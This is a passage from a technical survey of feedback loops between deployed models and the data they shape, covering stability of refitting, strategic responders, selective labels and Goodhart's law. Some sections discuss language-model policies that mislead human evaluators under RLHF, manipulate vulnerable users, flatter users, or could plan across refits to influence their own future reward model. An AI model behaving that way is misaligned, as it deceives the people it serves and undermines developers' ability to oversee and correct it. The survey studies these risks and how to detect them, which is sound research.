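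The counterexample is a chain of steps with two possible actions at each, one safe and one that may end the run. The same action is safe at every step, and the environment sets which one it is so that the deployed policy does as badly as possible. With ten steps and a 20% risk for the unsafe action, a policy that picks either action with equal probability at every step survives 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. By mixing policies that lean very slightly towards one action or the other, the learner can make both versions of the environment occur equally often, still with about 35% survival. A policy that always took the first action would then survive every time in one version and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time in the other, an average of 55%. The mixture is therefore unstable, and Mandal proves that every other mixture is unstable too. Changing the action at a single step gains nothing on average,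 so a learner that adjusts one step at a time would not move away from this mixture.

This obstacle disappears for a model that only writes text. Xu notes that the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word or word fragment, so the transitions are fixed whatever the reward model does. Mandal's theorem then yields a stable mixture of policies without any limit on how sharply the rewards respond. However, the proof uses an algorithm that updates every state separately, which is impractical for language. If the policy acts as an agent among people and other software, its transitions can change too, and the guaranteed accuracy worsens as their range of variation widens.

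### What the designer can do about it

The designer of the loop chooses τ and can set it high for any policy, but the policy then makes less use of its reward model. If people's preferred answer scores 0.1 more than the alternative, the two-answer policy produces it 52.5% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.995% of the time at τ = 0.01. Training on mathematical problems shows a similar trade-off. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a KL weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but led to substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. The designer also cannot set τ for outsiders who tune their own systems to do well on the same automated scorer.

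Refitting more cautiously has a smaller downside. In the two-answer loop with τ = 0.01, suppose the developer moves the reward model only 1% of the way towards each new best fit. Starting from 0.1, the parameter is within 0.001 of zero after ten refits, whereas full refits swing between −1 and 1 forever. Smaller steps work here because each response overcorrects. If people instead gave A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, a reward model that started at 0.1 would lead the policy to produce only A. The data would then contain only A's score of 1, so the reward model would settle at 1 for A and −1 for B, although B is the better answer. Smaller steps would only slow this down. If the loss is convex, developers can also use a stable mixture of past reward models.

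A large ρ does not prove that refitting will fail, as the simulated bank showed. In the two-answer loop, giving the reward model a separate score for each answer would solve the problem at any positive τ, because fitting it to any batch that contained both answers would give each its correct score of −1. But at τ = 0.01, an answer that scores 0.3 less than the other appears about once in 10¹³ outputs, so to get such a batch the developer would have to keep old examples or deliberately request new ones.

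### Measuring the response

Whether refitting converges for a particular system depends on the factor by which one full round multiplies the difference between two reward models. To measure it, a developer could take two slightly different reward models, train a policy against each with the same τ, collect judgements on each policy's outputs, and refit a reward model to each set of judgements. The factor is the difference between the new reward models divided by the difference between the old ones. For neural networks, the developer should compare the reward models' scores on a shared set of outputs instead of their parameters. The developer would also need to repeat the procedure with two identical reward models to find out how much of the difference comes from chance in training.

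If the factor stays below 1 for many such pairs near the current reward model, refitting should converge from there. Refitting might still converge if the factor is above 1, but the developer would have to check whether successive changes cancel or reinforce one another. Repeating the test at several values of τ would show whether the policy's response grows like 1/τ.

Such a test takes little compute at a small scale. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, four complete rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and simulated human judgements took about 35 hours on a single GPU. But small policies are the least likely to find rare scoring errors, so the developer would have to repeat the test with larger policies to see whether the factor rises.

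## Responders that remember past models and plan ahead

How loan applicants respond to a bank's new model depends partly on what they did under earlier ones. Someone who closed three credit lines last year cannot close them again. News of a new model also reaches some people long before others. The basic framework leaves out both effects, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, because its population has no memory. Some responders also plan ahead. A shopper who expects the shop to learn from every sale may refuse a fair price today to get a lower one next month.

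### Populations that adjust gradually

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model. If P(t) is the distribution in round t, then

P(t) = F(P(t−1), θ(t)),

where F is a fixed rule that the learner does not know. Convergence now means arriving at a *stable pair*, a model and a distribution that sustain each other. The model is the best fit to the distribution, and the distribution stays the same for as long as the model remains in use.

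Brown and colleagues assume that a unit change in the model moves the new distribution by at most ε, and that a unit change in the old distribution also moves it by at most ε. If ε is below 1 and the learner keeps deploying one model, the population settles on a single distribution. Refitting every round is guaranteed to converge if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

which is stricter than the original condition, εβ/γ < 1.

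One of their examples shows the difference. Let the outcome be 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction, with squared error as the loss. A refit predicts the latest outcome, so

θ(t+1) = 1 + 2εθ(t).

If the previous outcome had no effect, the factor would be ε instead of 2ε. At ε = 0.6, the gap to the stable prediction would shrink by 40% each round, but with memory the gap between successive predictions grows by 20% each round.

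Waiting for the population to settle before each refit does not help here. If the learner holds the prediction at θ, the outcome settles at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4, or 2.5 + 1.5θ. Each unit of prediction moves the outcome by 0.6 at first but by 1.5 in the end, because each round's response carries over into the next. In general, the eventual response is at most ε/(1 − ε) per unit. Replacing ε with this bound in the feedback ratio ρ gives the stricter condition. The same substitution changes the bound on the distance between stable and optimal models to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), where the "optimal" model is now the one with the lowest loss once the population has settled.

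Memory can also make refitting more stable. In the one-number population with a = 1 and b = −1.5, plain refitting swung ever further from 0.4. Refitting converges to 0.4, however, if each round's data are an equal blend of the previous round's data and the full response to the current model. Starting with both the prediction and the average outcome at 0, the predictions run 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406, 0.398. The population's slower response reduces overcorrection, much as fitting to older batches did. This population violates the stricter condition, so that condition is sufficient but not necessary.

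Brown and colleagues prove that when news spreads slowly, so that several groups respond to the same models with different lags, refitting still converges whenever the ordinary ρ is below 1. In their test with three groups in the credit simulator, waiting three rounds between refits reduced the number of refits at ε = 1 and ε = 25, but refitting every round took less time at every strength of response they tried. The lag also affected who benefited. At ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the bank refitted every round, and 2.09% more when it waited.

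A bank cannot easily tell whether it is in this situation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed rule F exists, let alone determine how sensitive it is.

### Stability under any history

Farina and Perdomo assume no fixed response rule and let the data in each round depend in any way on all the models so far. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces a *performatively stable sequence*, meaning that no single model would have done better on the same data by more than Regret(T)/T on average over the rounds. The proof is essentially the one for stable mixtures.

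The guarantee is weaker than for a population without memory. The data may never settle, whatever the bank does. A bank facing a memoryless population could also stop learning and keep drawing models from the mixture. That may not work here, because the same models in a different order might produce different data. The guarantee still concerns external regret, not policy regret.

To define policy regret exactly, write ℓₜ(x(1), …, x(t)) for the loss in round t, which may depend on every choice up to that point. Then

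Policy regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(x(1), …, x(t)) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x, …, x).

The second sum is the total loss the learner would have had if it had chosen x from the start, with the responder reacting to x throughout. External regret replaces only the latest choice in each round's loss and keeps the earlier choices as they were.

### A first choice that the learner cannot undo

The impossibility result of Arora and colleagues for policy regret, mentioned earlier, needs only a very simple adversary. Suppose a bank has two models. Its algorithm deploys one of them first with probability p of at least one half, and we can call that model A and the other B. The loss in the first round is 0. If the bank started with A, the loss is 1 in every later round whatever it deploys, and if it started with B, the loss stays at 0.

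The bank's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always deploying B would have given zero loss. Its policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2, and learning cannot reduce it because the losses are fixed before the bank has any data. External regret is zero, since both models have the same loss within any round.

Few real populations would keep punishing a learner forever for the first of a thousand models. Arora and colleagues therefore also consider adversaries whose reaction depends only on the learner's current choice and its previous m choices. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes m as a scale from zero, for an adversary that ignores the learner's past choices, to infinity, for one that may use all of them.

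Against a limited memory, the learner can hold each choice for a block of B rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single observation. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect earlier choices. In the rest, the adversary behaves as it would have if the learner had never chosen anything else. If the underlying algorithm has external regret R(J) after J rounds, its policy regret in blocks longer than m is at most

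B · R(T/B) + Tm/B + B.

Longer blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer observations. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best block length makes policy regret grow like T^(1/(2−q)). For a learner that picks from a fixed list and sees only the loss of its pick, q is ½ and policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best block length is 100 rounds and policy regret is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The corresponding external regret is 1,000. The learner can run the method without knowing m, but the bound grows in proportion to m + 1.

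### Exploiting a known learning rule

The adversary with a grudge only reacts to the past. A responder who knows how the learner updates can also choose its current behaviour to influence future models. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask how much such a responder can gain.

In a version of their main example, the responder chooses between two actions and the learner chooses among three models. Each cell of the table lists the responder's payoff first and the learner's second.

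| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A learner that refits on all past data always deploys the model that would have earned the most so far. Suppose the responder plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds. Model 1's total rises to 50, and Model 2's falls to −500. The responder then plays Bottom for the rest. Within 50 rounds, Model 1 loses its lead and the learner switches to Model 3, whose total is 0. Model 2 would now be the best choice, but its total takes the remaining 450 rounds to recover, so the learner stays with Model 3. The responder collects 2 in each of those rounds, about 900 in all.

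A responder's Stackelberg value is the best average it can get by committing to a fixed mix of moves against a learner who responds optimally. Here, with Top and Bottom as the moves, that value is 0. If the responder played Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best choice would be Model 2, and the responder would lose 2 a round. Otherwise, no model gives the responder a positive average. Deng and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a responder can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. In games like this one, it can get substantially more against many standard algorithms, namely those that favour whatever has the best record.

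External regret does not reveal the problem, because the learner's payoffs add up to about zero and no single model would have earned more. *Swap regret* does, because it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one model with another. Using Model 2 whenever it used Model 3 would have earned the learner 450. If an algorithm keeps swap regret low, the responder cannot average more than its Stackelberg value, and such algorithms exist for any finite list of models. Ordinary no-regret algorithms give the same protection if there are only two models to choose from, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

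Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the responder's best plan in general, and researchers are still working on such questions, as in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026).

### Why delay works against impatient responders

A responder that manipulates a learner usually accepts a loss now for a gain later. The learner can discourage this by reacting slowly, so that the gain comes too late to be worth the loss.

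In a simple example, a buyer values a product at 0.8 and can buy one every round at a price of 0.5, so refusing once gives up a gain of 0.3. The shop responds to a refusal by cutting the price to 0.25 for good, and the buyer gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If the cut comes in the next round, it is worth 2.25 to the buyer, so the buyer refuses. If it comes 30 rounds after the refusal, it is worth only 0.11, and the buyer accepts the original price. A buyer with a weight of 0.99 would still refuse, and the shop would have to delay the cut by 441 rounds to make that buyer accept.

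Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. Let κ be the weight on the next round relative to the current one, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the learner ignores everything from the last D rounds, today's action cannot gain the responder more than κᴰ/(1 − κ). To keep the responder within s of its best immediate payoff, a delay of

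D = ln(1/(s(1 − κ))) / (1 − κ)

rounds is enough. For s = 0.01, this gives:

| Weight on the next round, κ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient delay in rounds | 70 | 922 | 11,513 |

The learner then faces an almost myopic responder and needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors in the responses. Running D copies of such an algorithm in rotation works but can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues collect data in batches instead, which often gives much lower regret. For strategic classification, their regret bound grows with the fourth root of 1/(1 − κ), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is about 3 times larger at κ = 0.99 than at κ = 0.

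The weight κ can represent impatience or the chance that the responder will still be around. An applicant who needs one loan has little reason to mislead the bank for the sake of future ones, but a tutoring company that prepares pupils for the same exam every year may be very patient. As κ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit. For some problems, including pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues give methods that work without the learner knowing κ.

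### Who leads and who follows

Delay also changes the learner's role. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that whoever updates more slowly is the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the messages that get past it, and the filter's designer can choose it with their response in mind. If the filter refits every few hours and spammers change tactics weekly, the spammers benefit from choosing messages based on how the filter will adapt to them. Some ride-hailing drivers have led in this way by logging off together so that the platform's algorithm would register a shortage and raise fares, then logging back on.

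Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the two sides' speeds differ enough and the responders learn well, play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. It was already known that either side can do better leading or following, depending on the losses, and that following is never worse when the two sides' interests are directly opposed.

Their own results concern two standard learning problems in which both sides do at least as well when the responders lead. In a one-feature version of the first, the outcome is the feature plus noise, so the correct weight is 1. Everyone wants a high prediction and can raise their feature by up to 2 without changing their outcome. The learner fits a line through the origin, using half the squared error as its loss.

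| | Shift | Learner's weight | Responder's gain in prediction | Learner's loss beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Responders lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the learner leads, the weight is already fixed and everyone shifts as far as possible. When the responders lead, they know that a refit will set the weight at 1/(1 + shift²). They stop at a shift of 1 because a larger one would reduce the weight enough to lower the prediction. Myopic responders would shift by 2 under any positive weight, and refitting would settle at a weight of 0.2. In this example, the learner therefore does better when responders anticipate its refits.

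This example depends on the model having no constant term, because a learner that could fit one would subtract the common shift. The second problem, logistic regression, does not have this weakness, because only people with the unfavourable label change their features. Both sides again did at least as well when the responders led. In simulations, the advantage was clear when people could change their features a lot and favourable labels were not too common, and it disappeared otherwise.

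### Whether an AI policy plans across refits

In each round of retraining, developers train the policy against one fixed version of the reward model. If an output scores poorly now but would shift the next reward model in the policy's favour, it gets no credit for that shift unless the developer adds a term for it. This training usually favours a policy that is myopic across rounds, even if it plans many steps ahead within a task.

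Memory can enter the loop more easily than planning, for example if the developer uses the last round's policy as the new reference. This breaks the condition of Brown and colleagues, which allows the policy to settle in only one place for each reward model. A policy that produces only one answer will keep producing it under any later reward model, so the policy can settle in several places. Refitting may still converge, as it did in the two-answer loop for τ above 0.5.

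With a fixed reference and full training, the policy depends only on the current reward model, and the bound on its sensitivity applies. This would no longer hold if the policy took into account how its outputs will change the next refit. That could happen if a developer trained it on rewards summed over several refits, or if it had information about its own training and had acquired goals that extend beyond the current round. Its outputs would then depend on the refitting rule as well as the current scores, so proofs that assume a fixed response to each reward model would no longer apply. Low external regret would give the learner little protection, since the responder in the game of Deng and colleagues exploited a learner whose external regret was close to zero.

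A policy may score low because training stopped early, so a low score alone does not show planning. A better test would keep the reward model and the prompts the same and vary only what happens to the outputs. In one condition the policy has information that its outputs will go into the next refit, and in the other that the developer will discard them. A myopic policy should produce the same outputs in both. If the outputs differ, the developer can reverse the effect that judgements have on the next reward model and inform the policy of the reversal. A planning policy should then change its outputs in the opposite direction, but a policy that only writes differently when a prompt mentions training should not. The analysis by Haghtalab and colleagues suggests also varying the delay before the refit, because a policy that discounts the future should return to the highest-scoring outputs as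 the delay grows.

Besides looking for outputs that sacrifice current score, the developer would have to compare which of several equally high-scoring outputs the policy produces in each condition. A policy could choose among tied outputs for their effect on the next reward model without lowering its current score. In the three-model game, the responder likewise lost nothing by playing Top for 500 rounds, because its payoff under Model 1 was 0 either way.

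## Whether labels stay accurate after the data shift

A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid or whether a person approved of an output. The convergence theorems hold whether or not the recorded labels are correct, so refitting can settle on a model that fits false labels well.

### Where the truth of the labels enters

Label accuracy starts to matter when somebody claims that the fixed point is good. Let e(θ) be the average error of the recorded labels on the data that model θ produces. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in a data point, correcting the labels changes the performative risk by at most L·e(θ). Write θ_S for the stable model and θ* for the model with the lowest performative risk on correct labels. Measured on correct labels, the two satisfy

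PR(θ_S) ≤ PR(θ*) + 2Lε(K + Lε)/γ + L(e(θ_S) + e(θ*)).

The middle term is the bound from the original convergence theory. It shrinks as the population's response gets milder, but the last term need not. The last term depends on the label error under the stable model, which may differ from the error under the model in use when the labels were last checked. For a bank whose applicants only alter their files, the last term is zero because the bank still finds out later who repaid.

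### Accurate predictions that harm patients

When predictions change outcomes, a stable model can be harmful even if its labels are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit more from it.

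Suppose slow-growing and fast-growing tumours are equally common. Six-month survival is 70% for patients with slow-growing tumours, whether or not they are treated. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it is 50% with treatment and 30% without.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow growth | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast growth | 50% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
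| Squared error of the best fit | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Both measures of accuracy improve because the new policy made the two groups differ more. A refit lowers the forecast for fast-growing tumours from 50% to 30%, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and the model is stable.

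Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a model with a single yes-or-no feature, deployed in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if treatment helps every group and the hospital now treats only patients with good forecasts, deployment never lowers the AUC. A higher AUC therefore accompanies harm to patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, and benefit if it used to treat no one. By contrast, when a model directs preventive drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack, success lowers the AUC because the drugs prevent the events the model predicted.

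They also prove that if a model's forecasts match the observed frequencies both before and after deployment, the model has not changed any outcomes and is therefore useless for deciding on treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the original forecast of 50% no longer matches the survival rate of 30%, a sign that the policy has changed something. Refitting removes the mismatch but leaves the harm in place. Checking the labels would not help, because every recorded death is real. The hospital would have to learn how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment, for example by assigning treatment at random.

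### Labels only for accepted cases

A bank that lends only to people it expects to repay never learns whether the others would have repaid. If it lends only to groups with an expected repayment rate of at least 60%, and it believes one group's rate is 40% when it is really 80%, it makes no loans to that group and gets no data that could correct the belief. Selective labels therefore tend to preserve undue pessimism but not undue optimism, because a bank that overestimates repayment makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate when it refits.

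Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring and parole decisions have the same structure. In their policing model, the area with slightly more crime could eventually get every patrol. If two areas have equal crime rates and only patrols record incidents, the long-run split of patrols is random, drawn from a beta distribution set by the initial records. With one initial record in each area, every split is equally likely. If the initial records are the 609 and 379 incidents from two areas of Oakland, the first area would permanently get about 62% of patrols, although an equal split would be right.

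They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing system, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Over 300 one-year runs, the patrol shares varied widely and did not settle at the right proportions, and residents' reports did not cure the problem. Discarding some of the discovered incidents brought the shares close to the right values on average. This works because an incident in area A enters the data with probability proportional to

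(patrol share of A) × (crime rate of A) × (patrol share of B),

where the last factor is the chance of keeping the record. Swapping A and B leaves the product of patrol shares unchanged, so the records accumulate in proportion to the crime rates.

The correction is a version of an old survey method that weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of being observed. It cannot help a bank that rejects everyone in a group, because their chance of being observed is zero. The bank would first have to accept some applicants at random. If it lent to 50 people from the group it had misjudged, it would learn the group's repayment rate to within about 11 percentage points, and around ten of the 50 would default.

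### Models that label their own data

A model may also supply the labels for its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a photo service whose users accept automatic tags and post them online, where the developer later collects them as training data. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of photos are nurses and the rest are doctors who look like them. The most accurate classifier tags them all as nurses. A model that guessed "nurse" two thirds of the time would make more mistakes but preserve the proportions in the data.

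Their theorem concerns a share such as the fraction of photos tagged "nurse". If training never moves this share by more than δ from its value in the training data, and each round adds m human labels and k model labels, the share never drifts from its original value by more than

δ(m + k)/m.

If four fifths of new labels come from the model, the limit is 5δ. In a test where half of all images showed dogs, δ was small. Over 90 rounds, the share of images labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied four fifths of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved over the same rounds because the dataset grew.

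The result was much worse for photos of people's activities. In categories where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when four fifths of the labels came from the model, and to 95% when half did. More human labels made little difference because the training procedure itself exaggerated the imbalance.

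### Two answers and a judge who can be misled

When the policy is a language model and the labels are people's judgements, an output can affect its own label. Suppose a question has two possible answers. One is honest and useful, and judges mark it good 55% of the time. The other is worthless but persuasive. The reward model scores each answer by its approval rate, the penalty weight τ is 0.01, and the reference policy produces both answers equally often. The developer keeps old judgements, so every batch contains both answers.

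The first reward model wrongly scores the persuasive answer at 0.70 and the honest one at 0.55, and the policy produces almost nothing but the persuasive answer. The outcome of the next refit depends on how often judges approve it:

| Judges approve the persuasive answer | 40% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| New score, honest answer | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| New score, persuasive answer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
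| Policy's share of persuasive answers | 0.00003% | 99.3% |
| Average approval of the policy's answers | 55% | 60% |

One refit removes the worthless answer at 40%, but every refit keeps it at 60%. Both loops are stable after one round, and no convergence condition distinguishes them, because the new scores do not depend on how often the policy produces each answer.

The developer would see nothing wrong at 60%, because average approval would be higher than for honest answers. Collecting more judgements would only measure the 60% more precisely. Starting from a correct reward model would not help for long, because refitting on a few judged examples of the persuasive answer would raise that answer's score to 0.60. Judges' weakness for persuasion does not depend on the model, so it is part of what Hardt calls the stable signal. Refitting therefore recovers it along with everything else that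 judges reward.

Judges do not have to be very accurate for correction to work. At 40% they still approve many worthless answers and reject nearly half of the honest ones, but correction works here because they approve honest answers more often than worthless ones.

### Evidence that outputs mislead evaluators

The best-known experiment on this question has serious flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a policy against a reward model. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it raised the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. For the reading task, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%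 with a reward model built for the task and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the reading task cut the texts so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not see the text at all. They reran one of the three settings with full texts, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. They suggest instead that when the reward model cannot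 check the facts and the policy does not have them, an answer can earn a higher score only by sounding better.

An experiment on shopping advice provides cleaner evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given right after a conversation and another on *hindsight feedback*, meaning ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model was the evaluator during training. The researchers tested both chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement such as 8K resolution.

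| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and at most 1 for a suitable product. The chatbots' immediate ratings were practically the same, so refitting on them would have given the developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

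Hindsight helps because the simulator determines whether the television has 8K resolution without using what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the experiment simulated outcomes from a table of product features, and few real questions have such a table. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences of advice that unfold over many stages. A simulator with systematic errors would also produce false labels, which refitting would then confirm.

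Flattery can raise ratings without any false claim about a product. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a validating AI's answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

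*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a small amount of optimization makes a policy endorse users' beliefs more often if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than other answers. It also found that such reward gaps are common. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found many ties, and the strongest preferences for agreement were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Judges therefore probably favour the worse answer on some topics but not others, which a single approval rate for a whole dataset would hide.

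The problem remains when AI judges replace people. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well AI judges could tell whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. In one benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, meaning they marked an incomplete task as complete. The false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37% on tasks longer than 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the agent had finished.

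### What a designer must know to correct an objective

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are the strongest formal support for continual correction. In their model, a designer values L attributes of the world but can put only J of them into the machine's objective. Optimizing a fixed list of attributes does unlimited harm if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

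A two-attribute example shows how this happens. Let a be an attribute in the objective, such as advertising revenue, and b one left out of it, such as community well-being. Resources require a + b ≤ 0, and the designer's utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so more of either attribute is always better but matters less and less. The machine raises a by taking resources from b:

| a | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
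| b | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Utility | −3.1 | −2 | −3.1 | −20.1 | −148.4 |

Optimization helps at first and then does harm without limit. A designer who sees both attributes can stop the machine at a = 0.

For the general case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and the machine wastes no resources, then every gain on the objective also increases utility, as long as the world stays close to its current state. The designer must revise the list of attributes before the world changes too much.

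To do this, the designer must know the current level of every attribute at every revision, including the omitted ones. She must also know how much a little more of each is worth and what it takes to produce, and how far the guarantee extends, because that determines how long she can wait before revising again. In the example, if the machine moves a by 4 between revisions, utility has already fallen to −20.1 when she first looks. If she cannot rule out waste, switching the machine off immediately gives the best worst case. Even with all this knowledge, the guaranteed improvement ends once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. To reach the best possible state, the machine must also leave omitted attributes unchanged.

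The result therefore supports correction by a designer who sees the world accurately but can write only a short objective. It does not cover a designer who learns about the world from the machine's outputs. Judges who approve worthless answers 60% of the time do not know the current state, so their revisions could move the objective in the wrong direction.

### Audits, delayed outcomes and outside labels

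Randomly auditing a small share of labels can reverse the 60% result. Suppose an expert who always recognises the honest answer supplies a share q of each answer's labels. The honest answer then scores 0.55(1 − q) + q, and the persuasive one 0.60(1 − q). The honest answer leads once q exceeds about 4.8%, and at 10% the policy produces it 99.6% of the time. But if judges approved the persuasive answer 90% of the time, the expert would have to supply 26% of the labels.

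Random audits work poorly when deception is rare and targeted. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An audit of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users. Auditors must also be able to recognise the truth, which becomes harder as tasks become more difficult.

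Waiting for outcomes avoids relying on anyone's judgement, but in the meantime the policy keeps producing whatever the old labels favoured. Outcomes can also be available only for some choices. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not be rated lower in hindsight. As in the radiotherapy example, even a true outcome does not show what a different decision would have achieved.

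Labels from outside the loop help only if their source is accurate, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that residents' crime reports are inaccurate. Another approach, used in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to train a model to take account of a label for its evaluator's strictness, then set that label to "strict" after training. This lowered the rate of false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but the model remained sycophantic in three of nine training runs.

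## Evidence from monetary policy

Economists faced the problem of refitting long before computer scientists did. People set prices and wages partly by what they expect the central bank to do, so a new forecast or policy changes the data economists use to judge it. Monetary policy provides decades of data on real responses, whereas most experiments in performative prediction rely on invented ones.

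### Forecasts that the public can read

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a published forecast can come true, as did Simon. Both proofs assume that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which don't affect the outcome. Simon used the example of an election poll, while Grunberg and Modigliani used a commodity market, where the price depends on how much suppliers produce, which in turn depends on the price they expect.

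Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Suppose farmers who expect a price P plant enough to bring the price to 12 − ½P. If they all believe the forecast, a forecast of 8 comes true. But if half of them expect last year's price of 10 instead, a forecast of P leads to a price of 9.5 − ¼P, and the only correct forecast is 7.6. The forecaster therefore has to know how many farmers will believe the forecast as well as how they will react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) concludes that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even if it exists.

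A forecaster could also look for a forecast that comes true by trial and error. If all farmers believe the forecast and the forecaster always publishes last year's price as its new forecast, a first forecast of 0 leads to prices of 12, 6, 9 and 7.5, approaching 8. By 1965 economists were discussing this kind of correction, in which a forecaster adjusts to the public's response after a run of failed predictions.

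Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think social reactions are rarely continuous.

In 1961, John Muth built on the 1954 proofs by proposing *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's forecasts agree on average with those of the economist's model. This assumption puts the economy at a fixed point from the start but does not explain how people would reach it.

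### Goodhart's law and the money supply

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he made his 1975 remark about regularities that collapse under pressure. Until 1971 the Bank limited bank lending directly. It then removed the limits and planned to control the money supply through interest rates, relying on seemingly stable estimates of how much money people hold at a given income and interest rate. Over the next two years, broad money grew by roughly a quarter a year, far more than those estimates implied.

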